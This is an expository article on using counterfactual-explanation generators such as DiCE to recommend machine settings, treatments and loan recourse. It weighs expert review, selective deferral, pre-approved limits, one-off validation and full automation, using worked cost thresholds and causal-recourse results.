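# Human review or full automation of counterfactual recommendations in high-stakes decisions

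## How counterfactual generators recommend settings, and where a human can check them

In machine learning, a counterfactual is an input close to the actual one for which a trained model gives a different, desired prediction. Researchers introduced counterfactuals as explanations. In an example from *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025), a loan applicant earning £35,000 learns that the bank's model would have approved the loan at £50,000. The same output can be used as an instruction (earn £50,000, then reapply), and engineers and medical researchers have begun to use counterfactuals this way for machine settings and treatments. Someone then has to decide whether a qualified person should check each instruction before anyone follows it or a system may apply it directly.

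Heistracher, Wachsenegger and colleagues built a system of this kind for a milling machine, described in the 2024 conference paper *MOXAI*. Its prediction model, the trained model whose output the counterfactual should change, takes in air temperature, process temperature, rotational speed, torque, tool wear and product type. When the model predicts a failure, a counterfactual generator (the search algorithm) looks for values close to the current ones that would change the prediction to "healthy", and the system passes them to the operator.

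The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020) is useful here because it is synthetic and comes with the exact rules by which the process fails. Under one rule, the process fails if power, which is torque times angular speed, is below 3,500 W or above 9,000 W. Suppose the machine runs at 1,400 revolutions per minute (rpm) with a torque of 65 newton metres (Nm). Its power is about 9,530 W, and the model predicts a defective part. The generator returns 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm, or about 8,765 W. This pair is a recommended setting if it is presented to the operator as values to set now.

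### How the search works

The generator holds the prediction model fixed and varies the inputs. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as a minimisation over the candidate x′, with a weight λ that rises as the search goes on:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual input, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate, and y′ is the wanted score. The squared term is the prediction loss, which falls to zero as the score reaches y′. The second term is the distance from the actual input, summed over the features k:

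d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between its values and their median. Dividing by it puts newton metres and revolutions per minute on one scale, and makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot.

The search starts from random values and adjusts them step by step to lower the sum, using the same kind of optimiser that trains a neural network. If the score is still too far from y′, the generator raises λ to give the prediction loss more weight and solves again. Such searches can get stuck in a poor local solution, so Wachter and colleagues ran theirs from several random starts and kept the best result.

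On the milling machine, torque has a standard deviation of 10 Nm, which gives a median absolute deviation of about 6.7 Nm. If the median absolute deviation for speed is taken as 100 rpm, the setting of 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm lies 50/100 + 3/6.7, or about 0.95, from the actual input. Lowering the torque alone to 61 Nm gives a distance of only about 0.6 and also works, at 8,943 W, so a search for the single nearest answer would return that setting instead. Distances of this form generally favour answers that change few features.

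The nearest answer may be useless to the person who gets it, though, if it changes the one thing they can't change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore search for a set of k counterfactuals at once. Their generator, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

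The first two terms are again prediction loss and distance, averaged over the set. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + the distance between two counterfactuals). For a set of two, this is 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart. On the milling machine, DiCE might return 1,400 rpm with 61 Nm, 1,300 rpm with 65 Nm, and 1,350 rpm with 62 Nm. All three keep the power within its limits.

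DiCE also uses a different prediction loss. A squared loss keeps pulling the candidate towards a score of exactly 1, which forces larger changes than the user needs. DiCE's loss drops to zero once the model gives the wanted class a probability of about 0.73. The user has less to change as a result, but the recommended settings tend to sit just past the model's boundary. At 1,400 rpm and 61 Nm, the machine runs 57 W below the true limit, and another 0.4 Nm of torque would exceed that limit.

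After the search, DiCE tries to undo small changes in continuous features, one at a time, for as long as the prediction stays changed, so that fewer features differ from the original. Before the search, users of the DiCE library can set which features may vary and the permitted range of each, as InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE* explains. The 2019 method needs a model with computable gradients. For other models, the library offers random sampling, a genetic algorithm and a search through an index of data points, according to InterpretML's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*. Heistracher and colleagues used the genetic algorithm because it can favour candidates that resemble the training data.

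DiCE remains a common starting point. For example, *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (Bensalem, Djelil and colleagues, 2026) builds a new variant of it and notes that the original assumes independent features. Most methods are heuristics, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), so a generator usually doesn't guarantee the nearest counterfactual.

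### What can be right or wrong with a recommended setting

A recommended setting is valid if it changes the model's prediction, for example if the model returns "healthy" for 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm. It has outcome success if applying it produces the wanted result in the world, such as when the machine runs at those values and makes a sound part.

On this machine, a setting can be valid, meaning the model predicts "healthy", and still cause a failure. Under a second rule in the dataset, the process fails from heat when the speed is below 1,380 rpm and the gap between air and process temperature is below 8.6 K. Suppose the gap today is 8.4 K. That does no harm at 1,400 rpm, but at 1,350 rpm the process fails. If the model has learned the speed limit slightly wrong, as 1,340 rpm, it still predicts "healthy" at 1,350 rpm. An operator who follows that recommendation avoids a power failure but causes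 a heat failure.

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the prediction model computes. "The model predicts no failure at 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm" has full fidelity because it reports a direct output. "Torque alone drives the prediction" has poor fidelity if the model also relies on speed. Mothilal and colleagues point out that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model in this sense, and Microsoft's project page for DiCE contrasts them with explanations that only approximate a model. This helps somebody auditing the model, but it doesn't establish that the recommended settings would prevent a failure in the actual machine.

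A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles cases that occur in reality. In the milling data the process runs about 10 K hotter than the air, so a counterfactual with the process colder than the air is implausible. A counterfactual is actionable if it changes only what the person acting can change, within allowed limits. An operator can turn down the torque but can't change which product variant is on the table. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) adds a class of features that change only as a consequence of something else. Process temperature is probably one of these on a real machine.

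An example in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* (2023) shows why a list of changeable features isn't enough to rule out bad recommendations. A model has learned that fuel consumption is low when the engine is off, so the generator recommends keeping the current speed and switching off the engine. A driver can control both speed and ignition, but this combination is absurd.

A generator normally checks only validity. DiCE stops once the loss settles and the prediction has changed, or after 5,000 steps. A generator considers plausibility and actionability only to the extent that someone writes them into the search. Mothilal and colleagues expected a domain expert or the user to name the features that must stay fixed. Without such limits, their own test results included getting married as a way to reach a higher income. For engineering design, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling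 for Simulations* (2026) calls for limiting the search to values that respect physical laws and manufacturing constraints. Heistracher and colleagues let every feature vary in their experiment but said that real use would probably need restrictions.

Even validity isn't certain. On hospital triage data, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports average validity for DiCE as low as 68 per cent in one configuration. A computer can, however, test validity immediately by running the model again. The search does not test outcome success, because methods of this family work from the trained model, as *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) emphasises. Heistracher and colleagues could test it only because they had the failure rules for their synthetic machine, whereas a real factory would have to run the part.

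### Who acts, and who could review

The operator on the factory floor applies the recommended setting but is poorly placed to check it, because Heistracher and colleagues designed their system for operators who are unsure how to change the configuration. Such an operator can refuse a setting that looks bizarre but will probably accept 1,350 rpm. A process engineer who knows the machine's failure modes could catch the heat problem, but may not be on shift. The reviewer must also be able to see what has changed. Bensalem and colleagues consider a counterfactual potentially deceptive if it hides part of the required change from users who think in words such as "medium" or "high" instead of exact values. For example, if it moves one feature from "high" to "medium" and shifts another within "medium", these users notice only the first change.

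In medicine, a clinician or a patient changes a treatment, such as an insulin dose. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) calls DiCE well suited to healthcare, mainly because interpretability matters so much there. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* (2025) uses counterfactuals to recommend the treatment itself. Since a causal model of the patient is hard to build, the paper reduces the task to a two-class prediction and looks for inputs that flip it. A recommendation can therefore be valid, meaning that it flips the prediction, and still not produce the predicted outcome in the patient. A clinician with the patient's record can review the recommendation before prescribing, but if a patient receives a new dose on a phone at home, nobody reviews it unless the system sends it to the care team first.

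Most of the research literature is about applicants who want to reverse a refusal. Advice on how to reverse an unfavourable automated decision is called algorithmic recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) gives the example of Alice, a mortgage applicant whose bank suggests $10,000 more income, a new master's degree, or a combination of the two. A loan officer or an independent debt adviser could review that advice. Alice knows what she can manage, but she cannot see the model.

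Validity matters more to Alice than to the machine operator, because the bank's model partly makes the decision she wants to change, whereas a model's prediction has no effect on a milling cutter. If she reaches the stated values, she gets the favourable prediction, provided the classifier doesn't change before she reapplies, an assumption Verma and colleagues state explicitly. She must also be able to reach exactly those values, which is hard when changing one feature shifts others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) raise this causal objection in *Algorithmic Recourse*. Even if the bank approves the loan, it may be a poor outcome for Alice if she can't repay it.

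### Where the check can go

A human check can come before the generator goes into service, between the generator and the action, or nowhere. This gives five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the human does | On the milling machine |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review | A qualified person accepts, changes or rejects each recommended setting before anyone applies it | An engineer approves 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm, or refuses |
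| Selective review | An expert sees only the recommendations that a rule marks as risky or uncertain | The engineer sees only settings far from past production |
| Automation within pre-approved limits | An expert fixes the permitted features and ranges beforehand; the system applies whatever falls inside | The controller applies any setting inside an agreed range of speed and torque |
| Expert validation before release | Experts test the generator once on a sample of cases, then let it run | Engineers go through 200 past failures and sign off the software |
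| Full automation | No expert checks the individual recommendation | The controller applies 1,350 rpm and 62 Nm at once |

Full automation includes advice that goes straight to a layperson. If a bank's system e-mails Alice a counterfactual that no expert has read, the recommendation is fully automated even though a human will act on it. A system can also combine these arrangements. After a one-off validation, each later recommendation is usually fully automated, and a plant can automatically apply settings within the agreed limits and send the rest to an engineer.

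Pre-approved limits can exclude settings that work and allow settings that fail, even though they seem like a low-effort compromise between human review and full automation. In the milling example, if an engineer permits speeds from 1,400 to 1,500 rpm and torques from 24 to 57 Nm, every combination keeps power between 3,500 and 9,000 W and is fast enough to avoid the heat failure. But these limits exclude 1,400 rpm with 61 Nm, which also works, because separate ranges for speed and torque can't express a limit on their product. They also allow some failures. Under a third rule, low-quality product variants fail when tool wear in minutes times torque exceeds 11,000, which at 57 Nm happens once wear reaches 193 minutes. The engineer could set the limits only because the rules were known, and people who know the rules that well have less need of a learned model.

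Heistracher and colleagues come closest to validation before release. They want a domain expert to verify the counterfactuals and weed out nonsensical ones, which they see as the way to judge whether a fully automated generator would be suitable. They then conclude that the operator can "plainly trust" the recommendations with the help of a second explanation method, LIME, which approximates the model around a single case. That doesn't follow, because an approximation of the model would repeat its mistake about 1,380 rpm instead of exposing it. They also concede that their system can't suggest improvements for production scenarios outside its training data, so an expert would have to sign off again whenever the plant takes on a new product.

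## The arguments for and against expert review, and how to calculate the choice

The case for full automation starts with cost, because expert review requires a plant or clinic to pay for an expert's time on every recommendation. Heistracher and colleagues would instead use an expert's time once, before the generator goes into service.

### The case for automation

A generator can produce recommendations for forty machines at once during the night shift, which an engineer can't do. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) describes the delays and quality problems that follow when too few experts face too many decisions, such as long waits for a medical diagnosis. A recommended insulin dose that waits until Monday for a clinician may be useless by then. But AI can also produce errors at a scale and speed beyond human capacity, as In-Mind's *Human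 oversight of AI* points out. If the milling model has the heat limit slightly wrong, every machine in the same state is set to 1,350 rpm before anyone has looked at a failed part.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. According to the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), they have different ideas of correctness and acceptable risk. Technical staff may look at average performance over a population, while business staff ask whether a single outcome crosses a threshold. Software applies one standard throughout, but this is a smaller advantage for counterfactual generators, because a search that starts from random values can return different settings for the same machine on two runs, and a consistent generator will also repeat its mistakes.

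Heistracher and colleagues add an argument specific to machine settings. Modern equipment has many configurable parameters, but operators and engineers adjust only the few they understand well. Smaller batches make this worse because they increase the operators' workload. A generator can search all the parameters, but a reviewer who distrusts anything unfamiliar may reject the settings that would benefit the plant. However, if nobody has ever changed a parameter, the training data contains hardly any evidence of its effect, and both the model's prediction and the engineer's are close to guesses.

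Expert review costs money and catches no errors if reviewers approve everything. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to validate automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but many processed the notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. In Spain, an audit of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases.

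The VioGén figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 2 per cent of recommendations are bad, a perfect reviewer still approves 98 per cent of them. Review should be judged by how many bad recommendations get through, which an agreement rate doesn't measure. Robodebt is better evidence, but its managers had put throughput ahead of accuracy, so it is mainly evidence against review under such orders. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when approval requests are too frequent or time-pressured. That suggests giving reviewers fewer cases and more time for each, which makes each review more expensive.

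### The case for review

An expert may know something that the data doesn't contain. An engineer may have heard the spindle rattle this morning, or a clinician may know that the patient has stopped eating breakfast. In Leemann and colleagues' account of loan decisions, a model scores the applicant, and a panel of experts then adjusts the score for circumstances that the model lacks. Advice computed from the model alone can fail even if Alice, the mortgage applicant, follows it exactly, because it doesn't account for the panel's adjustment.

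One reply is that engineers can write their knowledge down as a constraint, or add a sensor, so that the generator can use it too. That works for a heat limit but not for a rattle that nobody expected. A second reply is harder for supporters of review to answer: reviewers often have no extra knowledge. If the engineer has only the same six inputs as the model, review just adds a second opinion on the same data.

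Review also looks attractive where errors are rare but severe, since avoiding one disaster can justify a lot of checking. But people are bad at catching rare errors. The EDPS calls it well documented that vigilance declines when a system seldom fails. In X-ray security screening, software partly remedies this by inserting fictional threats into the images at unpredictable intervals and immediately telling screeners which ones they missed. A plant could likewise add known bad settings to the engineer's queue, without ever running them, to measure how many the engineer catches.

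Conditions change after training, such as when the plant switches to a new cutter supplier or the bank adopts a new lending policy. An expert can know about this the day it happens, while the model reflects the old data until someone retrains it. Retraining can also invalidate advice already given. In *Counterfactual Plans under Distributional Ambiguity*, Bui, Nguyen and Nguyen (2022) calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that a set of counterfactuals will stay valid, using only the means and covariances of the model's future parameters. They then adjust the set to raise that probability. So a computer can handle part of the problem without an expert checking each case. But the bounds cover only validity, and someone still has to estimate how the parameters will move.

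Accountability is an argument for expert review even if the reviewer catches no errors. If a dose harms a patient, a named person approved it and has to answer for it. The EDPS objects that this easily makes reviewers scapegoats for faults in the software or the organisation. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable chemotherapy in some cases. The provider assumed that oncologists would catch such errors, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an association of data protection authorities, similarly argues in a resolution that human oversight is not an adequate remedy for a fundamentally flawed system.

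Reviewing settings might also preserve the skill to run the machine when the software is down, but approving someone else's answer isn't much practice. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists over-reliance, reduced situational awareness and loss of skill among the possible effects of automation, even when humans make the final decision. An engineer gets more practice by writing down a setting before seeing the generator's. The EDPS suggests this order as a way to detect excessive deference to the software, but it means doing the work twice.

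### Calculating the choice

Most of these arguments turn on how often the generator fails and how many of the failures a reviewer stops. Let the failure rate r be the share of recommended settings that do harm or don't work when someone applies them. A bad setting costs H on average, and a good one gains G. Both count against leaving the current settings alone, which therefore scores zero. Under full automation, the average value of a recommendation is

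−rH + (1 − r)G

A reviewer costs c per recommendation, including the cost of any delay. The catch rate k is the share of bad recommendations that the reviewer stops, and the false rejection rate q is the share of good ones that the reviewer stops. If the old settings stay in place after a rejection, the average value under review is

−r(1 − k)H + (1 − r)(1 − q)G − c

Subtracting the value of automation from the value of review leaves

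rkH − (1 − r)qG − c

This is the harm that review prevents, minus the gain it throws away, minus its price. Review is better than automation when the result is positive, which means when

r > (c + qG) / (kH + qG)

For illustration, suppose the costs are H = 1,000, G = 50 and c = 10, and the reviewer has k = 0.6 and q = 0.1. The threshold is then 15/605, or about 2.5 per cent.

In simulation, Heistracher and colleagues found failure rates of 2 per cent with their best prediction models and 32 per cent with their worst. At 2 per cent, 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad. The reviewer stops 12 of them, saving 12,000, but also blocks 98 good ones, forgoing 4,900, and charges 10,000. The plant ends up 2,900 worse off than under full automation. At 32 per cent, the reviewer stops 192 of 320 bad settings, which saves far more than review costs. The plant still loses money overall, however,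 so it would do better to leave the settings alone.

| Failure rate | Automation | Review, k = 0.6 | Review, k = 0.2 | Leaving the settings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 29 | 26.1 | 18.1 | 0 |
| 5% | −2.5 | 12.75 | −7.25 | 0 |
| 32% | −286 | −107.4 | −235.4 | 0 |

With these costs and k = 0.6, review is the best of the three options only when the failure rate is between about 2.5 and 7.9 per cent. Below that range, automation is better, and above it even reviewed recommendations lose money on average.

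If the reviewer is weak, review may not be the best option at any failure rate. With k = 0.2, review overtakes automation only at a failure rate of about 7.3 per cent, and by then both are worse than leaving the settings alone. Review is the best option at some failure rate only if k − q is greater than c/G + c/H, which is 0.21 here. A reviewer who rejects 10 per cent of good settings must therefore catch more than 31 per cent of bad ones to be worth using. Even with c = 0, automation is better than review at failure rates below about 0.8 per cent, because the reviewer blocks some good settings.

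A reviewer who repairs bad settings instead of blocking them also gains G from each repair. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, this adds at most 0.6 per recommendation, too little to change the result.

For simplicity, the calculation treats k as a fixed property of the reviewer, which is probably false. *Who Should Do What?*, a paper on delegation between humans and AI, models the human as weighing whether effort is worthwhile and adjusting it to the AI's accuracy. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. If reviewers put in less effort as the generator improves, k falls along with r, and both changes reduce the value of review. Experiments with professionals give some idea of realistic catch rates,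 but a plant needs its own figure. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption.

### Validating the generator once, then automating

Validation before release is attractive because experts can run one careful test, with proper tools and enough time, instead of hurrying through ten thousand approvals.

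With the invented costs, the test has to show that the failure rate is below 2.5 per cent. Engineers have to apply the settings and inspect the parts to establish this, because reading the recommendations isn't accurate enough. Suppose engineers with the same k and q as before read 200 settings, of which four are bad. They will probably object to two or three of the bad ones and about twenty of the good ones, and conclude that 11 per cent fail when the true figure is 2 per cent.

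Even then, 200 trials may not be enough. Four failures in 200 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and the threshold lies in the middle of that range. If all 200 settings worked, the engineers could rule out rates above about 1.5 per cent and automate. A plant can scrap some test parts, but a clinic can't try 200 unchecked insulin doses, so its evidence would have to come from simulations or from a period of full review.

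The result also goes out of date as tools, products and patients change. The EDPS discusses monitoring by sampling, in which people check a subset of decisions after the system has carried them out. This can reveal a rising failure rate, but only after some of the harm has happened. It may also miss poor performance for a small group if the sample includes few of that group's cases. The EDPS therefore recommends representative samples, and more checks where risk is high or confidence is low.

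Validation before release is most convincing where failures are cheap enough to test and conditions are stable.

### Sending only some recommendations to an expert

Selective review applies the same threshold to one recommendation at a time. Let p be the estimated probability that a setting will fail. With the invented costs, the system should apply the setting if p is below 2.5 per cent, send it to an engineer if p is between 2.5 and 7.9 per cent, and discard it if p is higher, unless the engineer can repair it.

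Reviewing only some recommendations can be better than reviewing all or none when their risks differ. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 recommendations each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and the other 200 each have a 6 per cent chance. The average is 2 per cent, so full automation yields 29 per recommendation and full review 26.1, as before. Sending only the 200 riskier ones to the engineer yields about 33.3. Higher stakes lower the threshold for review, to about 0.25 per cent for a case where failure would cost 10,000 instead of 1,000.

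Computer scientists study such rules under the name "learning to defer". *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces the joint training of a predictor and a deferral rule to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), and the inclusion of human decisions in the cost function to Madras and colleagues. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the basic rule, which is to consult the expert when the expected reduction in loss is greater than the fee. The threshold above is this rule with explicit terms for the harm, the gain and the reviewer's mistakes.

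Later work relaxes the assumption of a single expert who is always available. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system can also choose to gather extra information for the expert, so someone who would do worse unaided may become the best choice. For the milling machine, the system might fetch a vibration reading before calling the engineer. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) assumes a fixed budget for human checks and an AI whose reliability on each task is initially unknown. Its algorithm learns where checks are most needed.

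Some experimental evidence supports deferring some cases to people and not others. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) used noisy images that three groups of people had labelled, and set the penalty for each consultation at one-twentieth of the penalty for an error. The learned rule sent some images to people and left the rest to the classifier, and it balanced performance against consultation penalties better than the alternatives did.

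The experiments by Agarwal and colleagues are more informative because they tested whole policies. The researchers paid about 1,500 US adults to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and showed them the probability that GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, assigned to each statement being true. People did better than the model when that probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside this range. In a second experiment, a policy that automated the confident cases and left the uncertain ones to people reached 74.9 per cent accuracy. Full automation and having people decide every case with the model's help each reached about 73.3 per cent.

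The gain from sending some cases to people is small, and it shrinks as models improve. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues repeat the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that people respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The share of statements that should go to people falls from 45.5 to 13.9 per cent, and the advantage over full automation falls from 2.3 to 0.4 percentage points. These figures don't transfer directly to machine settings or doses. The participants were laypeople, and every error counted the same, whereas in the invented example the harm from a bad setting is twenty times the benefit of a good one. When errors are that harmful, an expert can be worth consulting even if the system is fairly confident.

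This calculation depends on p being calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines a confidence score as calibrated if predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. Suppose the system estimates a 1 per cent failure probability for the 200 settings that actually fail 6 per cent of the time. It applies all of them unchecked, and each is worth −13 instead of the 8.3 it would be worth with review. The plant then gets the same result as under full automation, although people there believe an engineer is checking the dangerous cases. If the system instead estimates 6 per cent for all 1,000 settings, the engineer has to review every one.

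Good calibration is hard to achieve with counterfactual generators. The prediction model's own score is a natural candidate for p, but *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) notes that classifier probabilities are often poorly calibrated and overconfident. The search makes this worse, because looking for inputs with favourable scores tends to turn up inputs whose scores are too favourable. When there are many input variables, a naive search may even produce what *Getting a CLUE* (2020) calls adversarial inputs, which change the prediction but nobody can act on. For example, the milling model with the wrong speed limit may assign a high probability to 1,350 rpm being safe, and selective review would then let the setting through.

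Some newer generators take uncertainty into account during the search. The method in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the probability of the wanted class while keeping down the uncertainty from a lack of data. Once that probability passes 0.5, it also keeps down the uncertainty from noise in the process. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about which type of model is right. Such methods should help with settings far from past production, but they can't help much if every candidate model has learned the same mistake from the same data.

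Recalibration is the other remedy. Agarwal and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of true statements in its bin. They could do this because they had about 42,000 statements with known answers. A plant would need a record of how recommended settings performed when applied. Once review begins, the settings that the engineer rejects never run, so nobody learns whether they would have failed, and the record is thinnest for the risky cases. A plant could fill this gap by occasionally running a rejected setting on scrap material, but medicine has no equivalent of scrap material.

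In a checklist, the EDPS (2026) asks for stricter oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter approaches where it is lower. But it warned in 2025 that a system may detect high uncertainty and continue anyway if nobody has built a way for it to hand over the case.

### What the calculation leaves out

H stands for all the harm, but the organisation that chooses between automation and review may bear only part of it. If a clinic bears a tenth of the harm from a bad dose and the patient bears the rest, the clinic's own threshold rises from 2.5 to about 23 per cent. Even if it calculates its own costs correctly, the clinic could then automate a system that makes its patients worse off on average.

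The formula doesn't account for consent either. A patient may accept a 2 per cent risk of a bad dose after talking with a doctor and still object to a system that imposes the same risk without asking. Leemann and colleagues read EU data protection law as giving people a right to object to fully automated decisions, and such a right doesn't depend on the expected value.

Averages also treat one loss of 1,000 as equal to a thousand losses of 1, which is reasonable when the loss is scrap metal but not when it is a death. One response is to set H very high. At H = 100,000, the threshold falls to about 0.025 per cent, and a trial would need about 12,000 applications without a single failure to show that a generator is that safe. For irreversible harm, the evidence needed to justify automation may therefore be impossible to collect, though the reviewer's catch rate isn't guaranteed to be high enough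 either.

Finally, errors may occur together. A failure rate of 2 per cent could mean 20 scattered failures in every 1,000 settings, or one hot day in fifty on which every setting fails. On that hot day, forty machines go wrong at once and the engineer has minutes to look at each alert. The reviewer can also miss the same cases as the model. This was a minor problem in the fact-checking experiment, where the correlation between human and AI assessments was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones. It is likely to be worse where the model has learned from the experts' own past decisions, as Leemann and colleagues assume for loans.

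## Formal results on when a changed prediction fails to change the outcome

The calculation above took the failure rate r as given. That rate depends first on whether the prediction model is accurate for the settings the generator picks. Accuracy on a test set doesn't establish this, because a test set consists of ordinary cases and the generator may pick unusual ones.

### Model reliability

Suppose the model is wrong about a share ε of ordinary production, and the generator picks settings from any region at most M times as often as they occur in ordinary production. If every recommendation is valid, the failure rate is at most M × ε. For example, if ε = 0.5 per cent and M = 4, at most 2 per cent of the recommended settings fail.

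But a free search does not ensure that M stays small. The milling model from the first section puts the heat limit at 1,340 rpm instead of 1,380. If the machine seldom runs between those speeds on days when heat matters, the model can be 99.5 per cent accurate and still be wrong about every setting in that gap. A search for nearby settings that look healthy may then repeatedly return settings in the gap.

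A generator that recommends settings close to those used in past production keeps M lower, which supports Heistracher and colleagues' preference for candidates that resemble the training data. Software can also count how often the machine has run near a recommended setting. If the machine has almost never run there, and no engineer knows the heat limit, only a trial run can show whether the setting works.

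Plenty of nearby data may not be enough either, because the data records what happened when machines ran at certain values, which can differ from what happens when somebody sets those values.

### Changing one feature moves others

Karimi and colleagues illustrate their causal objection with a loan. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the model approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. Her total is $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, which brings her total to $225,000 (85,000 + 5 × 28,000). She would then need a raise of only $10,000 instead of the $25,000 in the salary counterfactual.

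In this case the advice is merely too demanding, but in another of their examples it may fail altogether. A farming team wants a higher yield from its rice paddy, and a counterfactual recommends a site at a higher altitude with everything else unchanged. But the temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, so the model may predict the same poor yield at the new site.

Karimi and colleagues predict the effect of an action with a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes plus a remainder specific to the individual. With a balance of $25,000 and a salary of $75,000, the applicant has a remainder of 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000, or $2,500. They then replace her salary with the new value, $85,000, and recompute everything that depends on it, which gives a balance of 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500, or $28,000. Their method searches for the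 least burdensome set of actions whose recomputed result changes the prediction, whereas an ordinary generator searches for the nearest point with a different prediction.

They also prove that, whatever the causal relations are, acting on a counterfactual guarantees the new prediction if and only if the features acted on have no effect on other features. If they do have an effect, a person could hold the other features fixed, but that may be expensive or impossible, as with the temperature on a hillside.

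On the milling machine, a speed of 1,400 rpm and a torque of 61 Nm give a power of 8,943 W, just within the 9,000 W limit. Many motors speed up slightly when the load falls. If this one gains 10 rpm as the torque drops from 65 to 61 Nm, the power is 9,007 W and the process fails. A gain of 5 rpm would be harmless. A process engineer would probably know that the speed can drift but might not know by how much, which a short test run would measure.

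In medicine, even a perfect trial can't always show what an action will do for one person. Suppose half of the treated patients recover and half of the untreated patients do too. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. Both possibilities fit the trial results but imply different advice for the next patient. A trial can therefore establish how often a type of recommendation fails without showing whether it will fail for a particular patient. A clinician can't tell from the recommendation either, without other information about the patient.

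### Changing the prediction without changing the real state

The guarantee proved by Karimi and colleagues covers only the prediction. Suppose a part is defective when tool wear exceeds 10, vibration is 0.4 times wear, and the model flags any vibration above 4. In normal production this model is never wrong, since vibration passes 4 exactly when wear passes 10. At wear 12 the sensor reads 4.8. The operator can clear the flag by moving the sensor so that it reads 3.9, but the part will still be defective. Fitting a tool with wear 9 lowers the reading to 3.6 and also prevents the defect.

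Moving the sensor even meets the condition that guarantees a new prediction, because the vibration reading affects no other feature. So a perfectly accurate model and a correct account of how its inputs affect one another can still produce useless advice, because neither includes the fact that vibration is a symptom of the wear that causes the defect.

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup call a favourable prediction "acceptance" and a change in the real state "improvement". In their example, a hospital uses a model to turn away visitors who probably have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may be admitted but is just as infectious, whereas vaccination lowers the actual risk of infection.

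Their method therefore puts the real outcome Y into the search. It looks for the cheapest action a that satisfies

P(Y = 1 after action a, given what is known about the person) ≥ γ

where γ is a chosen level of confidence, such as 0.95. Because only causes of Y can raise this probability, the method never recommends treating a symptom.

König and colleagues compared the improvement-focused method with ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse in simulations whose causal rules they knew. In one simulation, an employer predicts programming skill from degrees, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The other two methods recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as adding commits (recorded changes to code). Wherever such gaming was possible and easy, the share of people who actually improved under those methods was close to zero. The improvement-focused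 method recommended a degree or more experience, and most people who followed its advice improved. But that advice was harder to carry out, averaging about 4.2 on the study's measure of effort, against 1.3 to 1.8 for the other methods.

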